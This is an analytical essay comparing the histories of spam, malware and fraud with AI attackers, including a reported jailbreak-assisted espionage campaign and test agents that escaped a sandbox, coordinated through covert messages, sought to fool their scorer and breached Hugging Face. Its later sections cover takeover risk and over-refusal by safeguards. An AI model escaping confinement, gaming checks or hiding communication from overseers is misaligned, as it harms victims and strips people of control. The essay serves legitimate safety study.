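In the 1990s a spammer usually handled everything from the mailing list to the warehouse. By the time Thomas and colleagues wrote, the same scam might involve a dozen independent parties. For example, someone advertising fake handbags on Twitter could buy the accounts from a dealer, who paid other people for internet connections, phone numbers and solutions to the puzzles that websites use to block automated sign-ups.

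This makes individual suppliers easy to replace. In 2013 Russian police arrested the alleged creator of Blackhole, a software package that infected people's computers when they visited a web page. At its height, Blackhole was behind about 30% of the websites that spread malware in this way. After the arrest, his customers were still free and had money to spend on a substitute, and their other suppliers were still in business. Several new packages soon took Blackhole's place. Their sellers had reason to compete for Blackhole's former customers whether or not they cared if the market survived.

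Markets can also preserve a method after its inventor is gone. Ukrainian police arrested five people involved in developing Zeus, a program for stealing from bank accounts, but somebody leaked its code and others quickly produced their own versions. Criminals constantly try new ways of making money, and although most of these methods fail, the few that bring in a lot of money attract imitators.

One such success was against fake antivirus software, which frightened people into paying to remove infections they didn't have. It earned its sellers about $130 million between 2008 and 2010. In 2011 police, banks and researchers froze the sellers' payments, and the business abruptly stopped. Ransomware replaced it as the main way of extorting money from computer owners. CryptoLocker, the best-known example at the time, demanded Bitcoin or prepaid vouchers instead of card payments. The survey doesn't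 establish whether the fake antivirus sellers switched to ransomware to get around the freeze or left and made room for others.

Removing only what is currently for sale may achieve even less. Twitter disabled several million fake accounts before dealers could sell them, but did nothing to make new ones harder to register. Dealers were selling accounts again within two weeks. They recovered quickly because the accounts, like the servers and websites in the other takedowns, were cheap to replace.

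Thomas and colleagues caution that researchers mostly see criminals who trade openly, and that it was still unclear how many criminals bought these services. Gangs that do everything themselves are harder to observe, and losing a key member could hurt them much more than it would hurt gangs that buy services.

### Who thought of the new methods?

Every member of these markets was a person who wanted something, usually money. The crowd in the invented example moved to trick B only because 100 spammers were already using it, and the example doesn't explain how those 100 came up with it. Selection can spread a good method, but somebody or something has to produce the method first.

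Changes in malware almost always came from a programmer. *Darwin Inside the Machines* (Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami, 2011) reports that attackers created more than 700,000 malicious programs in 2007 and that, as far as anyone knew, people had designed all the new viruses. It also describes variants that arose by accident, which qualifies Spafford's claim that programmers were the only source of change. Random damage to the CIH virus produced a version that most scanners missed. An error in Microsoft Word created thousands of variants of macro viruses, some of which could still spread. These accidents could help a virus avoid detection, but they didn't give it a new way of spreading.

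Accidents seldom achieve more because most random changes break a program. In languages that researchers have designed for experiments on evolution, anything from a few per cent to tens of per cent of changes leave a working program. For the code that ordinary PCs run, the figure is a fraction of 1%. Suppose it is 20% in an experimental language and 0.5% on a PC. The chance that a program still works after three random changes is then:

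- Experimental language: 0.2³ = 1 in 125
- Ordinary PC: 0.005³ = 1 in 8 million

Iliopoulos and colleagues argued that malware could be made to evolve, partly because it reproduces quickly. They knew of failed attempts but no successful ones.

On this view, the histories of spam, malware and fraud mainly show what determined people can do with simple tools. *Can We Make Crime Prevention Adaptive by Learning from Other Evolutionary Struggles?* (Ekblom, 1999) describes an older example, safe-cracking. Safe manufacturers adopted manganese steel because it resisted drilling. After the First World War, thieves began cutting through it with oxyacetylene torches, so manufacturers added layers of copper to carry the heat away. Thieves then turned to the locks, and some bought locks and took them apart to look for weaknesses. It is hard to see how anyone could do that without a plan. Even so, better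 alarms eventually left the thieves too little time to work, and most of those who couldn't defeat the alarms had to give up.

### Telling selection from planning

One possible test is whether new methods appear through small variations or deliberate redesign. Ekblom explains that biological evolution can get stuck because each step has to be useful or at least harmless, so a species can't go through a long period of being worse adapted to reach something better. A person can work for months on something that will be useful only when it is finished. For example, selection among working viruses is very unlikely to have produced the mutation engines that disguised them, because half an engine would have been useless.

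Small changes are much weaker evidence about whether an attacker has goals. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018) covers 14 years of competitions in which people could copy and improve one another's programs. Successful small changes to the best current entry outnumbered successful big innovations by 16 to 1. All the contestants were trying to win, so we should expect a long series of small improvements from people with goals as well as from blind variation.

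Timing can also help distinguish planning from selection. Selection works only after some attackers have failed, while a planner may act beforehand, as the sellers who stockpiled web addresses did. But someone could also have spare addresses for another reason and survive by luck, so messages in which the criminals discuss their plans would be stronger evidence.

The most direct test would be to follow the same attackers over time. If they change their methods after a setback, they are adapting as individuals. If they leave and people with other methods take their place, the population is changing through selection. PharmCash, the drug seller that kept opening new bank accounts, clearly adapted. Old kinds of spam persist alongside new ones, which suggests that many other senders didn't. Most studies can't settle the question because they track messages or malware rather than the people responsible.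 For example, *Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession* (Smith, 2014) compares the history of malware to the way one community of plants and animals replaces another. That may describe the sequence accurately, but the same sequence could occur if a few programmers kept changing their methods.

Planning and selection can also work together. *Blind and Incremental or Directed and Disruptive* (2021) argues that culture still evolves even when people direct cultural change. In criminal markets, people invent methods on purpose, and competition then determines which ones spread. A method can spread without anyone in the market understanding why it works or any leader choosing it.

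An adversary can therefore be hard to remove even if it has no mind, as Conficker shows, and a market can outlast its members without a common purpose. But in all these histories, people came up with the new ideas. The histories contain no example of an adversary without goals that kept finding ways past new defences, though they can't rule one out.

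## How have AI systems fared against defenders who respond?

AI systems have broken into real organisations' networks, but mostly before defenders had responded. The accounts of two large intrusions, disclosed in 2025 and 2026, describe only one occasion when defenders repaired a weakness and AI agents then found another way through. Nobody has shown that those agents had information about the repair.

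These cases still add to the older histories of spam, malware and fraud, in which people thought of nearly every new method. An AI agent, a language model that can run programs and work through many steps, can look for new methods itself.

### A spying campaign with human managers

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected a group using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state. People chose the roughly 30 targets, which included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic could confirm break-ins at only a handful of them.

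Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the detailed work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step. People also approved the use of stolen passwords and made the final decisions about which data to take.

Herley argued that most attacks on individually chosen victims are unprofitable because each victim takes too much work. Claude reduced that work. If a four-hour job needs only ten minutes of a person's time, one person can keep 24 such jobs going at once. In practice Claude saved less time, because the operators had to check its results. It sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery.

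Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful work, so the operators claimed to be employees of security firms carrying out defensive tests. This worked for a while, but the attack went on for so long that it was eventually detected, much as sending millions of emails exposes a phisher. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

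Anthropic doesn't report how long the campaign had been running, what the targets' own security staff did, or whether the group changed its methods after the bans. Most of the targets may have escaped because their defences were good, Claude made mistakes or Anthropic closed the accounts in time. The group also seems to have passed its access to some networks on to other teams, and closing a Claude account would not have removed those teams from those networks.

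Like the takedowns of criminals' servers, the bans took away a supplier, and how long that hindered the group depends on how soon it could find another. It could have opened new accounts under other names, or switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Anthropic would not have seen such a switch, because it can monitor only the use of Claude.

### OpenAI's repair and the agents' new route

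In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI had given them ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw. The agents ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have kept them off the internet. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

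Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and recorded reasoning. Both organisations study the risks of AI. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public.

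An estimated 30 to 40% of the ExploitGym targets were impossible by mistake, because the specified flaw didn't offer a way in. Many of the agents given these tasks looked for a way to fool the program that scored them.

The agents turned to a shared server that supplied them with software packages, one of the few things they could reach from inside the sandbox. Agents had been misusing it since May, when OpenAI was still training them, to leave messages for one another and to get onto the internet.

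| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the server | Investigated an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Used the server so heavily that it failed | Took it offline, cancelled the agents' access and blocked the routes they had used |
| 8 July | Reached the internet through a different flaw, after tests resumed on 7 July | Detected nothing suspicious until 19 July |
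| 19 July | Regained administrator control, using material that earlier agents had left behind | Investigated an alert and began shutting the tests down |

For most of this period, the agents faced a defender that either hadn't noticed them or had decided not to stop them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

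The repair of 5 and 6 July is the exception. Before the repair, agents had exchanged messages by leaving files on the server. OpenAI restricted the requests agents could make and fixed the flaw that had given them control. On 8 July, a day after the tests resumed, agents were exchanging messages through folder names and had found a previously unknown flaw that gave them a route to the internet.

These were new runs of the test, so the agents might have found the same route even if OpenAI had repaired nothing, although someone reading only the server's records could think they had studied the repair and worked around it. They may not have started from scratch, however. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when agents could use the server to reach the internet and each other, so the model could have learned that the server was worth exploring.

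The number of agents also helps to explain the speed. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them. Suppose that 20,000 agents search separately for a new route, and each has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding one:

- Chance that none of them finds a route: 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 14%
- Chance that at least one does: 100% − 14% = 86%

Of 20,000 agents, only two on average would find a route, and if the agents were isolated, the others would gain nothing from the discovery. In July, though, they could share it. About 1,200 agents used the new message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. OpenAI had fixed one flaw but left the agents able to communicate, and the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet understand how important that was.

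Some agents did change course individually. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then got around them through the server. This is clear evidence that an agent can find another method after a failure. But nobody was changing the controls in response to the agent.

The agents also persisted as a group. When an agent's run ended, its messages stayed on the board for later agents to use. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing the test, because the results would help the others. One agent assigned others as recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to take these risks. Suppliers in a criminal market replace one another because each wants the money, but these agents gave up their own chance of success, perhaps because OpenAI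 had trained them to collaborate.

### Two and a half days inside Hugging Face

Once on the internet, the agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about their test. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login details that people had accidentally made public, and posted them on the message board. By the next afternoon, agents were running commands on the company's servers, and about 700 eventually joined the attack. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator control of several groups of servers.

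Hugging Face later reconstructed what the agents had done. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number of actions each day, starting with the agents' escape from OpenAI's sandbox.

| July 2026 | Reconstructed actions |
|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 |
| 10 July | 1,135 |
| 11 July | 7,677 |
| 12 July | 3,892 |
| 13 July | 1,130 |

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* notes that most of these attempts achieved nothing, that the weaknesses were all familiar kinds, and that a skilled human attacker might have found the same route. The agents' advantage was that they could try thousands of possibilities without waiting for instructions.

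Hugging Face did have an active defence. Its monitoring software, which uses language models to sort real alarms from false ones, connected several weak signals and recognised an attack. But it did not mark the alert as critical, so the on-call staff weren't paged immediately. The worst of the intrusion took place over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) doesn't give the time of the alert, so outsiders can't calculate how long this mistake delayed the response.

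The agents spent about two and a half days inside the network, while intruders in Mandiant's 2025 cases went undiscovered for a median of 14 days. But on 11 July the agents carried out about 320 actions an hour, so a three-hour response that day would have given them time for almost 1,000 more. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week.

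Some fixed defences held without anybody having to respond. Two attempts to enter the main production database failed because it accepted connections only from approved addresses. The agents got further with the service that stores the company's source code, but other controls blocked an attempt to use it to obtain more passwords. Being able to make thousands of attempts with little effort gives an agent little advantage against a control that blocks them all.

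The article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East describes how the agents downloaded their tools again and restored their connections after routes failed and the temporary environments they were working in expired. This shows persistence, but the agents weren't responding to a defender's moves. The article's subtitle is therefore wrong to say that they rebuilt their access "whenever defenders closed one path".

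The AI systems did prepare for a defender who might act. They set some of their programs to restart if deleted, and they registered devices on the company's private network 181 times, often under new names. Criminals plan ahead in a similar way when they stockpile spare web addresses. These precautions would have defeated staff who removed one program or device at a time.

Hugging Face's staff instead shut down the service the agents had entered through, cut off their access to the internal network, replaced the stolen passwords and keys, and rebuilt the affected machines. The agents' own records support the company's statement that it cut them off on 13 July.

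The attack was already fading by then, so Hugging Face may have evicted a weakened attacker. Many of the agents' runs had ended at the same moment early on 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. The researchers don't know why. The agents had also found little that would help them fool the scoring program.

Some evidence suggests that the eviction worked. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July, although agents continued to attack OpenAI's own network until at least 19 July. But the agents may have left Hugging Face alone because it had nothing more they needed. To separate these explanations, someone would have to run the same agents against the same network, once with staff who respond and once without, and follow individual agents after each response.

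The harm was small for such a deep intrusion. The only customer content the agents accessed was answers to cybersecurity challenges, stored in five datasets. Part of the reason may be what the agents were looking for. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A ransomware gang with the same access could have done much more damage.

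### Safeguards that blocked the defenders

Hugging Face also used language models to investigate the attack, analysing more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. However, the providers' safeguards on the first models it tried blocked the work, because they did not distinguish between studying an attack and carrying one out. Hugging Face had to run GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers.

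These refusals were false positives, and they were harmful because they came while the company was dealing with a real attack. The agents weren't held back in this way because OpenAI had turned off the equivalent safeguards for its test. Wijk and colleagues think those safeguards would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, although they didn't test this. The spying campaign of 2025 shows that determined people can sometimes word their requests to get past a model's safeguards. A provider that makes its safeguards stricter to stop such people will also refuse more requests from defenders.

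### How OpenAI stopped its own agents

On 20 July, OpenAI first found evidence that its agents were responsible, 12 days after they reached the internet and a week after Hugging Face cut them off. It had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. An alert about its internal network on 19 July led it to discover the connection.

Its response was then fast and thorough. In the first hours of 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. The same day, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down all work involving the research model and its close relatives, though it found and stopped one more version on 29 July.

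OpenAI doesn't describe any agent that got around this shutdown. But OpenAI owned the computers the agents ran on and could switch them off, and few defenders have such power over their attackers. Spam recovered after the McColo shutdown because the people who wanted to send it were still free, whereas nobody outside OpenAI had an interest in restarting these agents. A company attacked by agents running on somebody else's computers would have to do what Hugging Face did, and could face the same attacker again.

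Even OpenAI could have failed if it had stopped only the agents that had done the damage. The agents that regained control of the server on 19 July ran on a different model but used signing keys and programs that the earlier agents had left there. Markets in criminal tools similarly keep methods available after police arrest the inventor, so defenders have to remove what an attacker leaves behind as well as stop the attacker.

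By 13 July, the agents had broken into two companies' systems but still had not found a general way to fool the scoring program. Within hours of setting up their message board, they had worked out how to generate the answer each task required. They didn't rely on this method because they expected the program to check whether they had obtained the answer through the specified flaw. They spent days trying to get past this check, but OpenAI had not included it, and the program would have accepted their answers.

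## How far do these histories apply to contests with AI systems?

These histories are good evidence about criminals who use AI, because those criminals still have to get past the same filters, banks and security staff. The histories are much weaker evidence about an AI system that could do irreversible harm by succeeding once, since no spammer, virus writer or fraudster seems to have had that power.

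The inference from past contests to AI has three steps:

1. Spammers, malware authors and fraudsters kept adapting for decades, and defenders who adapted in turn kept email, computers and card payments usable.
2. An AI system working against people would be another persistent, adaptive adversary.
3. Defenders who keep adapting can therefore probably contain it as well.

The conclusion follows only if whatever held the criminals back would also hold back the AI system.

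Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come close to making this inference in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether it is for marketing or phishing, so they would rely less on models refusing such requests and more on the email filters, browser protections and staff training that defenders developed over decades against human attackers. They argue that defences of this kind would also help against misaligned AI, which acts against the intentions of its developer or user. The record supports their claim about phishing more directly than their claim about misaligned AI, which would be a new kind of attacker. In phishing, a filter that checks a sender's history works the same way whether a person or a model wrote the message.

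### An attacker that doesn't need a profit

Criminals give up when attacks cost more than they earn, as Herley argued, and defenders have long benefited from this. But an AI system may pursue a goal that doesn't have to be profitable. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, were trying to pass a test and had no income to lose.

Some human attackers didn't need a profit, and defenders did less well against them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) reports that the WannaCry worm, which American prosecutors blame on North Korea, caused more than $4 billion in losses but collected only about $250,000 in ransom. Spies, who also don't need a profit, typically stayed hidden much longer than other intruders in Mandiant's 2025 cases.

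AI also makes attacks cheaper for criminals who do want money. Murphy and Stone argue that many poorly protected organisations have escaped so far because attacks needed skilled people, who were scarce and often feared arrest. Suppose that each attempt to break into a certain kind of small firm earns $500 on average, counting failures. An attempt that takes two days of skilled work at $400 a day costs $800, so it isn't worth making. If an AI agent can do the work for $50 of computing and $25 of a person's time, every such firm becomes worth attacking, even though its defences are as good as before. The number of past attacks on these firms is therefore a poor guide to how many they will face.

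### What could defenders cut off?

Takedowns hurt criminals most when they removed something slow to replace, such as a bank account. AI systems may not need bank accounts, but the most capable ones need expensive computers. Whoever owns those computers can switch the systems off, as OpenAI did with its own agents in July 2026. In this respect, an AI system may be easier to stop than a spammer.

The advantage lasts only as long as the system can't run elsewhere. Kapoor and Narayanan write in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that open-weight models are only months behind the most capable closed ones. Keeping a closed model away from attackers would therefore delay them by a few months at most.

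An AI agent could also try to use hijacked computers, as spammers did, but a home computer that can send spam may be unable to run a large model. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) suggests that agents confined to a botnet might be too limited to compete with a defender's agents.

Criminals also depend on the systems they abuse. A spammer needs email to keep working, so even a very successful one has a reason not to destroy it. The essayist Maxwell Tabarrok makes the related argument that rivals copy weapons, so an attacker who invents one will soon need a defence against it.

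Cullen O'Keefe replies in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* (2024) that people have weaknesses an AI system may not share. His deliberately crude example is a system that makes the air unbreathable, which would do it little harm if it no longer needed human labour to run. Present systems need people to supply electricity and replace broken hardware, so his objection concerns future systems.

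### Are the two sides evenly matched?

Spammers and filter writers were all people with broadly similar abilities. An AI system might invent new methods faster than people can respond.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will be meaningfully more capable than people who use AI. They think superhuman speed matters in only a few jobs, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, and that people in those jobs can automate the fast parts and stay in charge of the rest. They also made the testable predictions that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

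Kapoor and Narayanan find a precedent in fuzzers, programs that look for flaws in software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone could download one. They became a core tool for defenders, who have better access to the software they are testing. But a fuzzer only finds flaws, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face also chose a victim, broke in and looked for another route after a failure.

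Defenders have also faced attacks that moved much faster than people could respond, such as the Slammer worm. A firewall that is already running can stop the next such worm, so defenders don't have to match its speed. Lohn adds that defenders can slow intruders down, for example by requiring a person's approval before a computer encrypts its files.

Greater intelligence doesn't remove every obstacle. Lohn gives the example of a random password, which an attacker without other information can only guess, as fast as his computers allow. Engineers can also prove mathematically that some programs are secure. Even a superhuman attacker would then have to find a false assumption behind the proof, such as the assumption that the hardware works correctly. Most programs have no such proof, so for now this protects few systems.

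### Will defenders use AI well enough?

Defenders will have AI too. Narayanan and Kapoor think this often shifts the balance towards defenders, because they can find and fix flaws in their own systems before an attacker finds them.

Lohn describes another advantage for defenders. An intruder has to run his AI on the victim's computers or exchange data with a model elsewhere, and either could give him away. The defender can use the best model he can afford and give it access to everything on the network. Defenders lose this advantage outside the network, where an attacker can search publicly available code for flaws without anyone noticing.

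Lohn observes that installing security updates usually takes much longer than finding the flaws and writing the updates. Murphy and Stone are mainly concerned with what they call trailing-edge organisations, which neglect such work. They cite British government figures showing that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication.

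One example is Equifax, a credit reporting company. In March 2017 it learned of a serious flaw in a program it used and began installing the update, but it missed an old application. Intruders started their attack in May and stole records on about 148 million Americans. The company took about eleven weeks to notice. Years earlier, an audit had recommended automatic updates and an accurate inventory of the company's computers and software, but Equifax didn't act on it. A tool that found every copy of the outdated program might have prevented the theft. An AI tool for finding new flaws wouldn't have, because this flaw was already public.

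If organisations like this don't change, better tools on both sides will mostly help the attackers. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, further investment by both sides favours defenders only once investment is high enough, and an organisation that doesn't install updates may never reach that point.

Tabarrok gives a reason to expect such organisations to catch up. In *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* (2024), he imagines that $10,000 worth of drones could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier. The carrier's owner would buy any effective protection that cost less than $10 billion. Owners of more valuable targets can afford to spend more on defending them, so a new weapon changes the balance less than it first seems to.

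The argument works best when the people who pay for protection are also the ones who would suffer. Murphy and Stone note that companies are rarely liable for all the harm a data breach does to other people. If a breach would cost a company $1 million and its customers $5 million, preventing it is worth up to $6 million, but the company has reason to spend at most $1 million. Companies also tend to increase their spending after a successful attack. Kapoor and Narayanan share some of this concern: they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk, and call for investment in defending them.

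AI may also give defenders more to protect. Lohn expects it to produce more software, and more complex software, some of it with AI components that attackers can manipulate. He also worries that organisations will remove manual controls, such as a car's steering wheel, that people would need to take over after an attack.

### When one success is too many

Defenders against spam, malware and fraud could tolerate some attacks getting through, and they learned from them. A mail service, for example, could let a little spam through and use the complaints to train its next filter. After an irreversible harm, such as an AI system permanently taking power from people, defenders would have no chance to try again.

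Suppose that each attempt to cause such a harm has a 0.1% chance of success. Suppose also that the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the chances of the others. After 1,000 attempts:

- Chance that every attempt fails: 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%
- Chance that at least one succeeds: 100% − 37% = 63%

To keep the total risk to 1%, defenders would have to cut the chance of success per attempt a hundredfold, to about 1 in 100,000.

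An attacker's chance of getting into a system depends heavily on whether his AI finds the same ways in as the defender's. In an example of Lohn's, the defender's AI finds and blocks a million ways in, while the attacker's much weaker AI finds only a thousand. The attacker still gets in if one of his thousand isn't among the defender's million. Lohn gives no probability, but suppose the defender has blocked 99.9% of all the ways in and the attacker's thousand are a random sample of them all. Each then has a 0.1% chance of being open, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of getting in. If the defender's AI finds everything the attacker's can find, his chance is zero.

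Real attempts are seldom independent, because a failed attempt can alert the defenders. Suppose the chance of success on each attempt stays at 0.1%, but some failures allow the defenders to find the attacker and stop him permanently.

| Chance that a failure leads to the attacker's removal | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 43% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 1% |

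If defenders trace just one failed attempt in a hundred back to the attacker and stop him, the risk that he succeeds within a thousand attempts falls from 63% to 9%, because he rarely gets to make most of them. If they instead only learned from his failures, halving his chance of success per attempt after every 100 attempts, the risk would be about 18%.

The attacker may learn as well. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used a message board to share what they had discovered. An attacker whose chance of success starts at 0.1% per attempt and doubles after every 100 attempts has about a 50% chance of succeeding within 300.

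Defenders may also fail to remove an adversary completely. Spammers came back after takedowns, and some of OpenAI's agents used signing keys and programs that earlier agents had left behind.

A patient system could avoid early failures by waiting until it was likely to succeed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss dangerous abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release. They point out that advances in AI also improve the detection of deception, and that defenders can examine a model's internal workings. Banks have never been able to examine a fraudster's mind in this way. How much this access helps defenders depends on how well researchers can interpret what they find.

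Attempts can also succeed or fail together. If a thousand agents all try the same trick, and there is a 0.1% chance that it works, the chance of any success is 0.1%, rather than the 63% it would be if the attempts were independent. But if the trick works, it may work everywhere. Lohn warns that if a few AI systems write or defend much of the world's software, they could repeat the same weakness throughout that software.

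Defenders can also limit the damage a successful attack can do, which doesn't require them to notice that their defenses have failed. Lohn's examples include secure backups, paper ballots and keeping the nuclear arsenal off the open internet. But defenders have to set such limits in advance, so they need to know which harms are possible.

### What the record leaves out

People remember the attacks that still trouble them and forget the ones that defenders eliminated. In two studies, about half of the features of spam died out, but few of those would appear on a list of the tricks in use today. Someone working from that list could conclude that filters rarely eliminate anything, and so overestimate the attackers.

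Other omissions make defenders look better than they were. Email and card payments have decades of figures because they survived. A payment service that fraud ruined in its first year would have left few figures behind. The record also omits attacks that nobody noticed, including any by AI agents.

A contest that ended in disaster for everyone couldn't appear in the record, because nobody would be left to write it. This probably makes little difference to the histories of spam, malware and fraud, since none of these attacks seems to have come close to causing such a disaster. For the same reason, we can learn very little from these histories about attackers who could cause one. Even if the past 30 years had been a fair test, with a 5% risk of disaster each year there would still have been about a 21% chance of getting through all 30 without one.

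Smaller irreversible defeats do leave a record, because other people survive to write about them. Tabarrok argues that the offence–defence balance rarely changes, citing war deaths, which show no clear long-run trend as a share of world population. O'Keefe replies that death rates don't measure the balance directly and that the long-run trend isn't what matters most. Stronger societies have conquered or destroyed many weaker ones. If an attacker wipes out a society during a brief period of advantage, a later return to the normal balance doesn't help the victims.

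O'Keefe also notes that the deadliest wars have killed a growing share of the world's people since 1600. A commenter on his essay suggested that this might be because wars now involve more countries at once. The English Civil War, the commenter's example, killed perhaps 4.5% of the country's population but barely affected the world total. If the commenter is right, war may be no more destructive for the countries involved, but more of the world now suffers at once.

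Kapoor and Narayanan accept that early internet worms left the balance between attackers and defenders "completely upset" for a brief period, and that AI might upset it again. After the worms, people could clean their computers and install better defences. O'Keefe worries that an AI system might need only one such period to take power permanently.

### Where the published views part

None of these authors denies that defenders can adapt. They disagree about how capable the attacker could become before defenders catch up.

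The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, expects the attacker to become far more capable. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, it predicts that within 2 to 10 years AI will begin to improve itself in a loop, and that the resulting models will be capable enough to make Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments about what AI can't do "moot".

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the two expectations for AI progress. Three of their co-authors had also written *AI 2027*, a forecast in which progress accelerates rapidly once AI systems automate AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more gradual change, as with earlier technologies. In their own 2025 essay, they argue that AI developers already rely heavily on AI, so its role in research will probably keep growing without a sudden break.

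In the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path to losing control of AI into two steps. Greater capability first gives an AI system more power, and the system then uses that power against people. They think people can prevent the first step by limiting what AI systems can access and do. People who expect superintelligence are pessimistic about that, so they concentrate on making sure a powerful system wouldn't want to act against human interests.

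They therefore disagree mainly over whether people can keep a much more capable system from gaining dangerous power. The histories give Narayanan and Kapoor some support. Botnets greatly increased what spammers could do without giving them control of the mail services. But the mail services were improving over the same years, and the spammers never became much more intelligent than the engineers working against them, so the histories don't show what would happen if they had.

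The more reassuring analyses don't test this case either. Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent, and they forecast nothing beyond the advanced but controllable AI they describe. Lohn considers AI that surpasses the best human experts, but leaves out AI that could break what people now believe to be hard limits, because it is so difficult to reason about.

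Even without superintelligent AI, Lohn finds no single answer to whether AI will favour attackers or defenders. *Offense Defense Balance* (2025), a set of notes on the literature, quotes Bonfanti's similar conclusion from 2022 that it was difficult to establish which side would benefit more. Murphy and Stone are more pessimistic about trailing-edge organisations, but the danger they describe doesn't require superintelligence, only that attacks become cheaper and faster while these organisations stay slow.

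Bengio and colleagues describe the resulting problem for governments as an "evidence dilemma". AI systems are improving quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. Waiting for better evidence about card fraud costs money that banks can often refund, but evidence about an irreversible harm might not emerge until the harm has happened.
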